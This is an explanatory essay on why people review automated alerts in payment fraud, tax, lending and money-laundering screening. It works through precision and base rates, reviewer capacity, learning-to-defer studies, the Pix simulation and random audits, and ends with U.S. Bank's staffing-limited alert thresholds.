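# Why people review automated alerts in fraud, lending and criminal justice screening

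## How an alert reaches a human reviewer, and the reasons for putting one there

In human review of automated alerts, software screens a large number of people or transactions, flags some as suspicious or risky, and passes those to a person who decides what to do. Banks use it to detect stolen cards and money laundering. Tax and welfare agencies use it to detect false claims, lenders use it to pick out applications that need a closer look, and police forces use it to check camera matches. Courts and child-protection agencies use a similar system, in which a person decides every case and the software only supplies a score. The software may be a machine-learning model trained on past cases or a few written rules, such as one that flags every cash deposit above a certain amount. Most of what follows applies to both.

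### One payment, from data to appeal

Suppose someone buys a $900 camera from an online shop at two in the morning. The payment company's software uses the amount, the hour, the device, the delivery address and the card's recent history to compute a score, which rises with the estimated chance of fraud. If the score is above a threshold set by the company, the software creates an alert, which marks the case for a person to examine. This purchase scores above the threshold, so the payment goes on hold and the alert joins a queue.

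An analyst opens the alert minutes or hours later. She sees the score, the data behind it and perhaps a line on which items raised it. She can also check earlier orders to the same address or call the cardholder. Then she releases or declines the payment. If she releases a payment that the software recommended declining, this is an override, a decision that goes against the software's score or recommendation. If she declines the payment, the buyer can complain, and someone reviews the case again.

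The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs tax returns through much the same steps. It checks whether the income and wages are correct and whether the real taxpayer filed the return, according to Government Executive's *Taxpayer advocate highlights challenges for legit taxpayers tagged as fraudsters* (2023). When a filter flags a return, the IRS suspends processing before anyone has looked at it. In 2023, the only way to clear up a suspicion of identity theft online was through a private vendor, ID.me. The camera's alerts also take effect before anyone has looked, so an alert meant only to prompt a review has often already affected the person concerned.

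A company has to choose its threshold, because lowering it catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain the same trade-off with software that looks for cancerous skin lesions. Setting the software to find more of the cancers will typically make it mark more harmless spots as cancerous too. A lower threshold also creates more work, and a company can usefully raise only as many alerts as its available reviewers can examine in a given period, which is its review capacity.

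Some companies send people the doubtful cases rather than those with the highest scores. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), a paper largely from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes a model that handles most online purchases while analysts review the small fraction, 5% in its example, where the model is least certain. This design uses two cut-off scores. Payments below the lower one go through, the software can decline those above the upper one without review, and analysts review the rest.

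### What the rates measure

Say that the payment company screens 100,000 payments in a day, that 100 of them are fraudulent, and that its threshold gives this result:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Of 100,000 screened cases, 100 are fraud, which is a base rate of 0.1%. The system flags 80 of those 100 cases, so its recall, the share of fraud cases it flags, is 80%. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent cases, which is a false positive rate of 1%. This makes 1,079 alerts in total, so the alert rate, the share of all screened cases that are flagged, is 1.1%. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 80 out of 1,079, or 7.4%.

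People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alerts that are wrong. The company stops only 1% of honest payments, which sounds like a good system, and about 93 of every 100 alerts are wrong, which sounds like a terrible one. Both describe the same day. The link between them is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 1%, but the base rate increases to 10%, precision rises to 90%. The increase comes entirely from the target being more common, since the software is only as good as before.

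The confusion turns up in official figures. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019), an independent office within the IRS, gave "false positive rates" for refund-fraud filters between January and early October 2018: 63% for the filters aimed at identity theft and 81% for the rest. On the definition above, 81% would mean that those filters stopped four in five honest returns, which is plainly untrue. The following year's figure shows what the office was counting. Of every 100 refunds that the non-identity-theft filters stopped (leaving aside one large new filter), 71 turned out to be legitimate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Refund Delays Continue to Be Big Problem for IRS, Advocate Says*. That is the share of alerts that were wrong, so precision was 29%. The IRS calls this measure the "False Detection Rate", which is less confusing, and in a reply printed in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Fraud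 Detection* it gave a goal of 49% for its identity-theft filters in 2017. That is close to the rate of around 50% that fraud detection generally accepts, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's review of the literature on public and private programmes.

### Three places for the person

In one arrangement, a person decides every case with a score in view. Judges who rule on pretrial release work this way, as did advisers in Poland's public employment offices between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm there sorted jobseekers into three categories of support, and the adviser could change the category. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes the Polish case. In this arrangement, the software is meant to make decisions better or more consistent, and it doesn't reduce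 the number of cases people must read. Because the person sees low scores as well as high ones, she has a chance to correct errors in both directions.

In payment fraud and money laundering screening, the reviewer usually sees only the alerts. Everything below the threshold goes through without human review, so the software in effect decides those cases. The reviewer can raise precision by dismissing false alarms, but she can't raise recall. The 20 frauds in the table that scored too low never reach her queue, and any real fraud she clears by mistake lowers recall further.

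In some systems, the software acts on its own and a person reviews only the decisions that are appealed. The affected individual then has to find out about the decision, understand it and object in time. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, identifies this burden as a weakness of review after the event in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies on human oversight. Reviewing only appeals also gives reviewers a skewed view of the system, because people who gained from an error seldom appeal.

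Real systems don't always fit neatly into one of these arrangements. A tax refund held until the filer proves her identity falls between the second and the third. A person who decides every case but always accepts the software's recommendation adds little beyond formal approval. The EDPS says organisations should presume that a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on the software's recommendations.

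### Why the person comes after the alert

The most obvious reason is volume. Leitão and colleagues name fraud detection and credit scoring as fields where a wholly human process is impractical or too expensive. In the example above, the filter leaves 1,079 cases to read instead of 100,000 (at five minutes each, about 90 hours of work instead of more than 8,000). This helps only if the reviewers have those hours. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule", with many cases to get through, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*, a university news item. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks for a maximum workload per shift and for operators who have no other tasks while they review. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*,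 point out that analysts work different schedules and take days off, and they built a method that assigns alerts within each day's limits. They tested it on nine simulated analysts, so their results are relevant to assigning cases but don't show how tired people handle them.

The low base rate is another reason for human review. A company that acted on every alert in the example would mostly be declining honest customers. A reviewer is a second test, applied to a pool in which fraud is far more common than it was at the start, 7.4% against 0.1%. If she clears 90% of the false alerts and confirms 90% of the true ones, she declines 72 fraudulent payments and about 100 honest ones. Precision rises from 7% to 42%, but eight more frauds get through. So even a good reviewer can be wrong more often than right when she declines a payment. This calculation also overstates her accuracy, because it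 treats her mistakes as unrelated to the software's. If she looks only at the data that produced the score, the honest payments that scored high will tend to look suspicious to her too.

For this purpose, she needs skill with such cases and must form her judgement independently of the score. Two habits can undermine that judgement. Automation bias means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. If a reviewer does this with every alert, precision stays at 7.4%. Algorithm aversion means disregarding the output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, which is somewhat understandable in a reviewer who has just cleared twenty false alarms in a row.

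Neither habit is easy to detect from outside. Durham Constabulary in England used a tool called HART to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. The EDPS calls it a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its recommendation. But frequent agreement is weak evidence, since good scores would produce it too. A better check, which the EDPS checklist recommends, is to insert simulated anomalies into the work and record how accurately and quickly the operators respond.

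In the same checklist, the EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into production until its operator has fixed the fault. Taken literally, this principle would rule out most fraud filters, because reviewers routinely overturn a large share of the alerts they receive. It makes more sense for software that makes decisions than for software that flags cases for a person to review.

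Review also matters more where a wrong action does serious harm or is hard to reverse. If an alert has probability *p* of being right, acting on it at once is worthwhile only when *p* times the loss prevented exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm done to an innocent person. At a precision of 7.4%, the loss prevented has to be more than twelve times the harm. Declining a camera purchase might meet that condition, while freezing a salary account might not. Review raises *p* before anyone acts. It also slows the process, which Crootof, Kaminski and Price count as a purpose in its own right and call a "friction" role.

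These reasons for human review assume that the reviewer sees the case before the harm occurs, that she can release it on her own authority, and that waiting does little harm. The last condition was poorly met in 2018, when the IRS held legitimate refunds for about 40 days. The Taxpayer Advocate Service attributed the delays partly to the agency's reliance on manual processes, so human handling contributed to the harm. It also complained that the agency did not track how many legitimate filers in its identity-theft programme waited more than four weeks beyond the normal time. The IRS says its filters have since improved and that it cut the rate at which it selected legitimate returns by 52% in 2024. Yet identity-theft cases took 20 months on average to resolve in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection*. The EDPS wants more than one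 person to check high-stakes decisions independently, which also adds time, since a team that reads every alert twice gets through half as many.

A reviewer may also know or be able to find out things that aren't in the model's data, including things learned from experience that nobody has written down. Crootof, Kaminski and Price give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available. That assumption holds for nearly everyone, but a doctor who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions can correct for it. Similarly, a fraud reviewer can phone a cardholder and learn that she made the purchase herself.

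A reviewer's access to information the model lacks is perhaps the strongest reason for human review, because it explains how she could do better than a model that weighs the recorded data better than she does. She needs a source of information beyond what is on the screen, permission to use it, and enough knowledge of the field to see what is missing. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers a confidence score and a plain-language account of the system's reasoning, which help them judge the software but give them no new information about the case.

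Offenders and conditions change faster than models do. Leitão and colleagues note that buying habits shift, fraudsters adapt to the detection system, and the system's own actions change what happens next. A person can learn a new trick from a few examples, while a model typically needs many. Retraining is also difficult because the true outcome appears only for cases decided one way, which is known as the selective labels problem. If the company declines the camera payment, no chargeback will show whether it was fraud. A lender likewise never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An analyst who investigates can supply some of the missing answers.

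A reviewer can help improve the model only if the company records and uses her findings, and only if she reaches them independently. If she copies the model's score, the company feeds the model's own output back into it as evidence. A new kind of fraud that scores low will not raise an alert, so reviewers, who are best placed to recognise it, will see it only if the company also gives them a sample of cases from below the threshold.

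Finally, the law or the public may require someone who can answer for the decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify nine roles for a human in an automated process, including giving reasons that make the decision legitimate, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, and carrying liability or censure. A reviewer could fill these three roles without lowering the error rate. But she needs to understand the decision well enough to explain it and have the power to change it, because an explanation from someone who could not have decided otherwise is worth little to the person affected.

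Reviewers can have the formal power to override an algorithm but little practical ability to use it. The Polish advisers were allowed to override theirs, but the EDPS reports heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. The EDPS reads this as a failure of "fitting intentions", because the staff had the authority and the understanding but their managers wanted something else from them.

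### The reviewer as the one who takes the blame

Critics conclude from such cases that the person may be there mainly to absorb blame. In the best-known version of this argument, *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can serve as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator can take the moral and legal responsibility for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation.

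Her main examples are accidents. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot stopped working and control passed to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring such systems. They misread the situation, and the plane crashed within about four and a half minutes. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only late in the story that Airbus already knew of the sensor fault and had begun replacing the part. Elish argues that designers and managers had spread control among many people, while responsibility stayed with the pilot, whom US aviation rules name as the final authority.

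Applied to alerts, the argument is roughly that when an analyst with two minutes per case clears one that turns out to be a large fraud, the file names her but not the people who set the threshold, chose the data and decided how many analysts to hire. Green makes the related charge that a rule requiring human oversight lets an agency keep using a faulty algorithm, because the presence of a person makes it look safe.

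It is unclear how far Elish's argument applies to alert review. She writes about public perception rather than legal liability, and she accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine cannot be. She also does not claim that the pattern appears everywhere. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the public heard of the accidents only after long inquiries. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after a sudden, widely reported event in which the operator seems to have had a chance to act, but most wrong alerts harm people slowly and one at a time. Her pattern fits the case of a judge who releases a defendant who then kills someone much better than it fits thousands of delayed tax refunds, for which the public seems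 more likely to blame the agency.

Fear of blame can distort review even when no accident follows. The EDPS notes that operators may decline to override a system because they worry about the consequences if it later proves right. In its checklist, it asks organisations to record and analyse every override, which is a sensible way to find faults in the software. But if an organisation examines only the overrides, reviewers have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the score, which gives them a reason to agree that is unrelated to the case.

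## Payment and account-opening fraud: how reviewers' hours set the alert rate

A company that screens payments, or applications for new bank accounts, can approve a case, block it, or pay an analyst to review it. The cheapest choice depends on how likely the case is to be fraudulent, how much each kind of mistake costs, and how much the review costs. Analysts' time is also limited, so reviewing one case means leaving another unreviewed. A short calculation shows what the threshold for review should be when a company has enough analysts, and how much a shortage raises it.

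### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *b* the cost of letting a fraud through, *a* the cost of blocking an honest customer, and *r* the cost of one review. Approving the payment costs *pb* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*a*. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right, so that a review costs *r* and nothing more. Review is then cheaper than approval when *r* < *pb*, and cheaper than blocking when *r* < (1 − *p*)*a*. Both conditions hold when

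*r*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*a*.

If a missed fraud costs $500, a wrong block $100 and a review $5, review is worth its cost when the probability of fraud is between 1% and 95%. Below 1%, the expected loss from fraud is under $5, so the company should approve the payment without review. Above 95%, the expected cost of blocking an honest customer is under $5, so it should block the payment. Review is worth most when the probability is one in six, where approving and blocking each have an expected cost of about $83.

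A band that wide can contain far more cases than a company's analysts have time to read. When review capacity runs short, the full cost of a review is the analyst's pay plus the benefit of the other case she could have read in that time, which economists call a shadow price. If the shadow price is $20, the cost of a review rises from $5 to $25 and the band shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.75. Low scores are much more common than high ones, so most of the alerts that disappear come from the bottom of the band, even though the lower limit rises only from 0.01 to 0.05.

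The costs also vary from one purchase to the next. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, worked with a large online merchant and expressed the cost of each kind of mistake as a multiple of the purchase value. When the merchant wrongly declines a payment, it loses the sale only some of the time, because the customer may pay another way, but it may also lose her future business. When it approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the goods, returns the money and pays a surcharge to the card processor. It also risks attracting more fraudsters, and penalties if its fraud rate climbs.

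A review costs about the same whatever the customer is buying, so the band of fraud probabilities that go to review should be wider for expensive goods. If a missed fraud costs only $50 and wrongly blocking a legitimate purchase costs $10, the same five-to-one ratio as before, a $5 review is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is between 0.10 and 0.50. If a missed fraud costs $30 and the ratio stays the same, the band vanishes, and the company should approve or block every such purchase without review.

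The merchant in that study used a simpler rule, with two fixed cut-off scores of the kind described earlier. Scores ran from 0 to 1,000, with 82.1% of payments below the lower cut-off of 500 and 3.2% above the upper cut-off of 617. Analysts reviewed the payments in between, 15% of which were fraudulent, along with some others that separate rules flagged.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and this narrows the band from both ends. Suppose a reviewer catches a share *s* of the frauds she sees and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the honest customers. Review is then better than approval only when

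*p* > (*r* + *fa*) / (*sb* + *fa*),

and better than blocking only when

*p* < ((1 − *f*)*a* − *r*) / ((1 − *f*)*a* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

With the original $5 review, a reviewer who catches 90% of frauds and wrongly blocks 10% of honest customers is worth using when the probability of fraud is between about 0.03 and 0.61. For a perfect reviewer, the range is 0.01 to 0.95. If a payment is 80% likely to be fraudulent, blocking it automatically costs the company less than sending it to the imperfect reviewer, who lets one fraud in ten through.

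Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses a related calculation to find the review cost at which automation breaks even. The calculation accounts for frauds that reviewers would miss but not for honest customers they would wrongly block, so it makes review look somewhat better than it is.

### One month of applications

A hypothetical bank receives 1,000,000 account applications a month, of which 1% are fraudulent. At the threshold the bank has chosen, its software has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. These figures are invented but plausible. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) report a recall of 57.9% at the same false positive rate for a model they trained on synthetic applications resembling real ones from an anonymised dataset.

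The bank's software raises 5,000 correct alerts and 49,500 false ones. If each analyst reviews 1,200 alerts a month, the bank needs 46 analysts. If it has only 20, they can review 24,000 alerts, so the bank has to raise the threshold, for instance until recall is 35% and the false positive rate is 2%.

| | 46 analysts | 20 analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 50% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 2% |
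| Alerts | 54,500 | 23,300 |
| Alert rate | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Precision | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| Frauds below the threshold | 5,000 | 6,500 |

Of the 31,200 alerts that disappeared, 1,500 were frauds. At $500 each, they cost the bank $750,000, while the bank saved $156,000 on reviews. A manager who watched only precision would miss this loss and think the system had improved, because most of the lost alerts were false. Each lost review would have been worth about $24 and cost $5, and the $19 difference is roughly the $20 shadow price used above.

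On these figures the bank should hire, though it can hardly recruit and train 26 analysts within the month. Until it does, the number of analysts fixes the alert rate, and so the number of frauds that nobody looks at. (U.S. Bank capped its money-laundering alerts for the same reason.)

Whether hiring more analysts pays off depends heavily on how accurate they are. If they catch 90% of frauds and wrongly block 10% of honest applicants, the extra 31,200 reviews stop 1,350 frauds and turn away 2,970 honest people, and the net gain per review falls from $19 to about $7. If they catch 80% and wrongly block 20%, the extra reviews lose money, and the bank is better off with the smaller team and the higher threshold.

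The bank could instead leave the threshold where it was and have 20 analysts take alerts in order of arrival. They would read 24,000 of the 54,500 alerts and, even if they made no mistakes, find about 2,200 frauds, compared with 3,500 at the higher threshold. If the bank approves whatever they don't reach, it will miss more fraud than it would with a higher threshold and a shorter queue.

### Learning to defer

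Analysts have different strengths. One may be good at spotting stolen identities and poor at other kinds of fraud, and the model may be better than all of them on some alerts. Learning to defer means training a system to choose which cases to decide itself and which person should get each of the others. Leitão and colleagues point out a weakness in the older design, which sends people the cases where the model is least certain. On some of those cases the analyst is guessing too, and her time would do more good on cases where the model is slightly more certain but she is better than the model.

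The early versions of learning to defer, from 2018 onwards, suited fraud teams badly. They needed a human decision on every training case, and the versions for several people needed a decision from each person, which few teams have the hours to provide. Some versions trained the deciding model together with the part that assigned cases, so the deciding model learned little about the cases likely to go to analysts. Its score was no use to an analyst on the cases she received, and if analysts were away, the model had to decide cases it had never properly learned. The methods also assigned each case without regard to the others, so one outstanding analyst could receive all of them.

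Alves and colleagues designed their assignment method, DeCCaF, to avoid these problems. An alert model first scores every application and flags those above a threshold. The researchers tested a threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate and a lower one that gave 15%. About 11% of the flagged applications were fraudulent at the 5% rate and only about 6% at the 15% rate, the same trade-off as in the bank example.

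The method then assigns the alerts, using one model to estimate the chance that an alert is fraudulent and another to estimate each analyst's chance of deciding it correctly. The second model can be trained on a single past decision per alert, which is all that a working team normally produces. For each batch, such as one day's alerts, a solver looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, weighted by the cost of the errors, that keeps every analyst within her limit for that batch. Because the limits enter only at this last step, a manager can change them every day without retraining either model.

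In the main test, one missed fraud counted as much as about 18 wrongly rejected applicants. The table shows weighted errors per 100 alerts at the 5% false positive rate, counting each missed fraud as 1.

| How the alerts were decided | Cost per 100 alerts |
| --- | --- |
| Reject every alert | 4.79 |
| Model decides every alert | 4.58 |
| Random assignment to model and analysts | 4.0 |
| Earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
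| DeCCaF | 3.4 |

Alves and colleagues ran six scenarios, combining the two alert rates with three ratios between the costs of the errors. They report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, which is roughly DeCCaF's lead over the earlier method. In the scenario where the alert rate was lower and wrong rejections cost least, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

Each of the nine simulated analysts behind these results is a formula that takes the true answer for each application and flips it with a probability that depends on the applicant's details and the model's score. The researchers set the error rates so that each simulated analyst would, on average, do better than rejecting every alert. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is therefore little evidence of whether real analysts add anything.

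They had a fair reason for using formulas. The FiFAR paper found only two public datasets with enough decisions by identifiable people to train such a system, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and one of 1,471 tweets. FiFAR was an attempt to fill that gap with 50 synthetic analysts. Some rely heavily on the model's score, and some are more likely to reject older applicants. The dataset also varies how many cases each analyst can take and how many are absent.

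But people, unlike a formula, can react to a queue made up entirely of hard cases. Alves and colleagues note that companies routinely evaluate analysts on their accuracy, so a system that gives the hardest alerts to the best analyst will make her look worse. They suggest also sending each analyst some random cases and judging her on those.

More basically, real analysts' mistakes may not be predictable enough for such a system to learn. Even with synthetic analysts, the estimates of when an analyst would be right ranked cases worse than chance in the two scenarios with the lowest penalty for wrong rejections. The 8.4% is best read as what careful assignment could save if analysts differ in stable and learnable ways, not as a forecast for a real team.

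### Scores and explanations in front of real analysts

A company can also try to get more out of each hour of review. The cheapest way is to show the analyst the model's score, perhaps with a note on which details raised or lowered it. Feedzai tested this with real analysts, and a later experiment with the same people led to a different conclusion.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave three fraud analysts real payments from an online merchant, scored by the merchant's existing model. The analysts decided some cases from the transaction data alone, some with the score added, and some with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from three widely used programs, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which estimate how much each detail of the payment contributed to its score.

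The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. With the score added, they were faster but much less accurate. Explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Under the cost calculation, the score would therefore help a company only if the time saved was worth more than the extra mistakes cost.

This looks like automation bias, but the experiment's design leaves room for doubt. Half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the analysts' normal queue. A habit of approving most payments works well at 15% but would produce many errors at 50%. The experiment also measured unweighted accuracy, so missing a $2,000 fraud counted the same as wrongly declining a $20 order.

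Amarasinghe and colleagues ran the later study with the same merchant and analysts, on payments the analysts had not seen. They kept the fraud rate at its real 15% and used 500 payments in each condition, up from 200 or 300. They measured the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost through wrong decisions, instead of accuracy, using the costs described earlier. Analysts could also pass a case to a senior colleague, as in their ordinary work. The researchers added two placebo conditions, with random or irrelevant explanations, to check whether analysts would respond to anything that looked like an explanation.

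They found no evidence that the genuine explanations added anything. Their study is the better guide to the merchant's problem because its payments, options and measure were all closer to the job. But it included very few people, so it can't rule out a modest benefit, or a larger one for novices.

The result fits the earlier point about information, because these explanations rearrange data that the analyst already has on her screen. Passing a case to a senior analyst can add information, since the senior analyst may do further research or contact the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this as much more likely to reach the right answer but much more expensive. For a team short of hours, it therefore suits only the few cases where approving and blocking both look costly.

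### Alerts that expire

Analysts have much less time to review an instant payment than an application for a bank account, which can wait a day. Brazil's central bank runs Pix, an instant payment system that handled about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025. Each transfer settles within seconds and is final, but a bank may first hold a suspicious outgoing transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system, and a transfer in the simulation goes through if nobody has reviewed it by the deadline.

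After that the money is hard to get back. In 2025 the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the value of the claims it accepted, mostly because the receiving accounts were already empty. In a case from the central bank's training material, thieves moved R$863,000 from five victims through a chain of accounts in under five hours, and the money left the first accounts within two to four minutes.

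The simulated team has six analysts, who take six minutes to review a typical alert. Zeimarani and colleagues compared several ways of using them. One rule has a fixed threshold for alerts and a higher threshold above which it blocks the transfer without review. Another, which they call capacity-aware, blocks nothing automatically but raises the alert threshold as the queue grows. The table gives the average results under three staffing plans. With no intervention, victims lost 78.5% of the stolen value.

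| Staffing | Rule | Alerts that expired unread | Fraud value lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six analysts, shifts matched to traffic | Fixed, with blocking | 2% | 12.1% |
| | Capacity-aware | about 1% | 22.1% |
| Same hours, spread evenly over the day | Fixed, with blocking | 52% | 27.1% |
| | Capacity-aware | 3% | 26.7% |
| Three analysts, shifts matched to traffic | Fixed, with blocking | 77% | 32.0% |
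| | Capacity-aware | 12% | 31.4% |

The timing of shifts mattered about as much as the size of the team. Six analysts with their hours spread evenly over day and night let half of the fixed rule's alerts expire, because they had little to do at some hours and far too much at others. Matching the shifts to the traffic cut this to 2% with the same total hours. When alerts have a deadline, review capacity needs to be measured by the hour, because a monthly total, such as the 24,000 reviews in the bank example, doesn't show these shortfalls.

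With enough analysts, the fixed rule did better because it stopped the most suspicious transfers without using any review time. In the most common fraud, the victim is tricked into sending the money herself, and the simulated analysts refuse only 55% of those transfers. They also wrongly refuse 3% of honest ones. With the costs in the dollar example, a reviewer like that is worth using only up to a fraud probability of about 0.29, above which an automatic block is cheaper.

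With half the team, the fixed rule kept raising more alerts than the analysts could review and lost its advantage. In a first set of runs, the capacity-aware rule appeared to outperform the fixed rule with four analysts, but ten further runs, with the test set in advance, did not confirm this.

Automatic blocking works well only if the score is accurate. When Zeimarani and colleagues made the simulated score much less accurate, the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate transfers in 20 days. Fraud losses and harm to the blocked customers totaled nearly eight times the value of the fraud at stake, so the bank would have done better to let every transfer through.

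These percentages are not estimates for any real bank. The analysts' speed and accuracy are assumptions with no public source, and the simulator applies the same rule at every bank in the country at once, which makes stolen money easier to stop. The simulated recovery rate was close to the real rate for 2025 (9.6% against 9.0%) but below the real rate for February to April 2026. The comparison between staffing plans is more useful than the loss figures, though it also depends on real analysts' speed and accuracy.

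What happens to unreviewed cases at the deadline also determines who is harmed by a shortage of analysts. In Pix, a flagged transfer goes through if no one has reviewed it by then, which harms fraud victims. The US tax authority keeps unreviewed refunds on hold, so its backlogs harm honest taxpayers.

### The evidence needed before removing review

A company without enough analysts will be tempted to let the software approve or block more cases by itself. To judge whether this is safe, the company needs more than the score. It needs to know how often the software would be wrong on those additional cases. Its own records are a poor guide to this, partly because of the selective labels problem and partly because reports of fraud arrive late.

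Deng proposes random audits to supply the missing evidence. The company picks a fixed share of all cases at random, whatever their score, and analysts establish which are fraudulent. The company then counts the frauds among the audited cases below a proposed approval threshold and calculates a cautious upper limit for the true fraud rate. It adds an allowance for how much that rate may have changed since the audits. If the total is within the company's declared limit, it may approve such cases without review. Otherwise, analysts continue to review them. The same test applies to automatic blocking, where the company counts honest customers instead of frauds.

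Deng's example uses one day of online payments from a public dataset, with a limit of 2% fraud among approved payments. Of 6,643 completed audits below the proposed threshold, 85 had found fraud, or 1.3%. The cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the procedure approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments without review and sent the other 490 to analysts. Analysts also audited 308 of the approved payments, for a total of 798 reviews, or about a quarter of the day's payments. The true fraud rate among the approved payments was 1.48%.

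The number of audits required rises steeply as the limit gets stricter. If the audits find no fraud at all, and the company accepts a 5% risk of being wrong, the smallest sufficient number is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − limit),

rounded up. That is 149 audits for a limit of 2% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Deng's own requirement is higher, because the procedure tests many thresholds on many days and has to keep the total risk of error low.

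Audits use the same analysts' hours that automation is supposed to free. For the online payments, auditing 5% of cases left analysts reviewing 27.0% of all cases, because there was too little evidence to automate much. Auditing 10% lowered that share to 23.2%. Auditing 20% raised it to 29.5%, and auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits themselves had become a large part of the work. A company that skips audits to save time may end up reviewing more cases.

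The allowance for change matters even more, and audits can't determine it. Deng proves that no number of past audits can guarantee anything about today's cases unless the company assumes some limit on how fast fraud changes. In the one-day example, the audits were 15 days old on average and the margin was under a tenth of a percentage point, so an assumed drift of only 0.007 points a day would have ruled out that threshold. Across the whole test on online payments, the procedure automated 84.4% of cases with no assumed drift, 5.4% with an allowance of 0.05 points a day, and none with 0.1. Fraudsters adapt deliberately, so an assumption of no drift is hard to defend, and the companies with the most to gain from automation may be unable to justify it by this standard.

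There was even less evidence for automatic blocking. Of the three historical datasets that Deng tested, only the one on Bitcoin transactions ever supported it when at most 5% of the blocked cases could be honest. The payment companies described above routinely block their highest-scoring cases. They may have better data than the public datasets contain, but they may also not have checked whether their data support automatic blocking.

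Deng simulated all of the audits by revealing the datasets' existing labels, so no analyst took part. A real audit would be less reliable because analysts miss some frauds. If they miss half of the frauds in the sample, the measured fraud rate will be half the true rate, and a threshold that should fail may pass. Audits therefore need more careful work than ordinary review, such as a call to each customer, so each audited case takes longer than the alert it displaces.

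A stretched team can gather little evidence about the fraud it misses. The bank with 20 analysts has 700 reviews left after its 23,300 alerts. If it used them on random applications from below the threshold, where 0.67% are fraudulent, it would find about five frauds, which is consistent with anything from roughly 2,000 to 16,000 missed frauds a month. To get a better estimate, the bank would have to review fewer alerts. For every 1,000 reviews it moved from the lowest-ranked alerts to random audits, it would miss around 50 frauds and find about seven.

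## Money-laundering alerts at U.S. Bank: a limit set by staffing

From at least 2007, investigators at U.S. Bank checked small samples of cases that fell just under its alert thresholds. They found so much suspicious activity that some staff wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank had too few investigators to read the extra alerts, and in April 2012 it stopped the testing instead. The U.S. government's case against the bank, settled in 2018, left an unusually detailed record of how a large bank can limit its monitoring to the number of alerts its staff can review.

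### From a rule to a report

Money laundering means moving criminal money to make it appear legitimate. Banks look for it with software that monitors customers' transactions. In 2004, U.S. Bank began using a commercial program called SearchSpace. It ran two tools, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate. The "Security Blanket" scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer, and a set of rules called queries searched for particular signs of laundering. Either tool could raise an alert, and an investigator then decided whether the activity was suspicious. If it was, the bank had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the U.S. Treasury.

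The legal test for filing a suspicious activity report explains why an alert isn't enough. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) says a bank must report transactions of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money or are designed to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, if it knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts". Software can show that a customer who usually deposits $2,000 a month has just deposited $60,000, but someone has to look into it to learn that she sold a boat. The test refers to what the bank knows, though, and doesn't mention a human reviewer.

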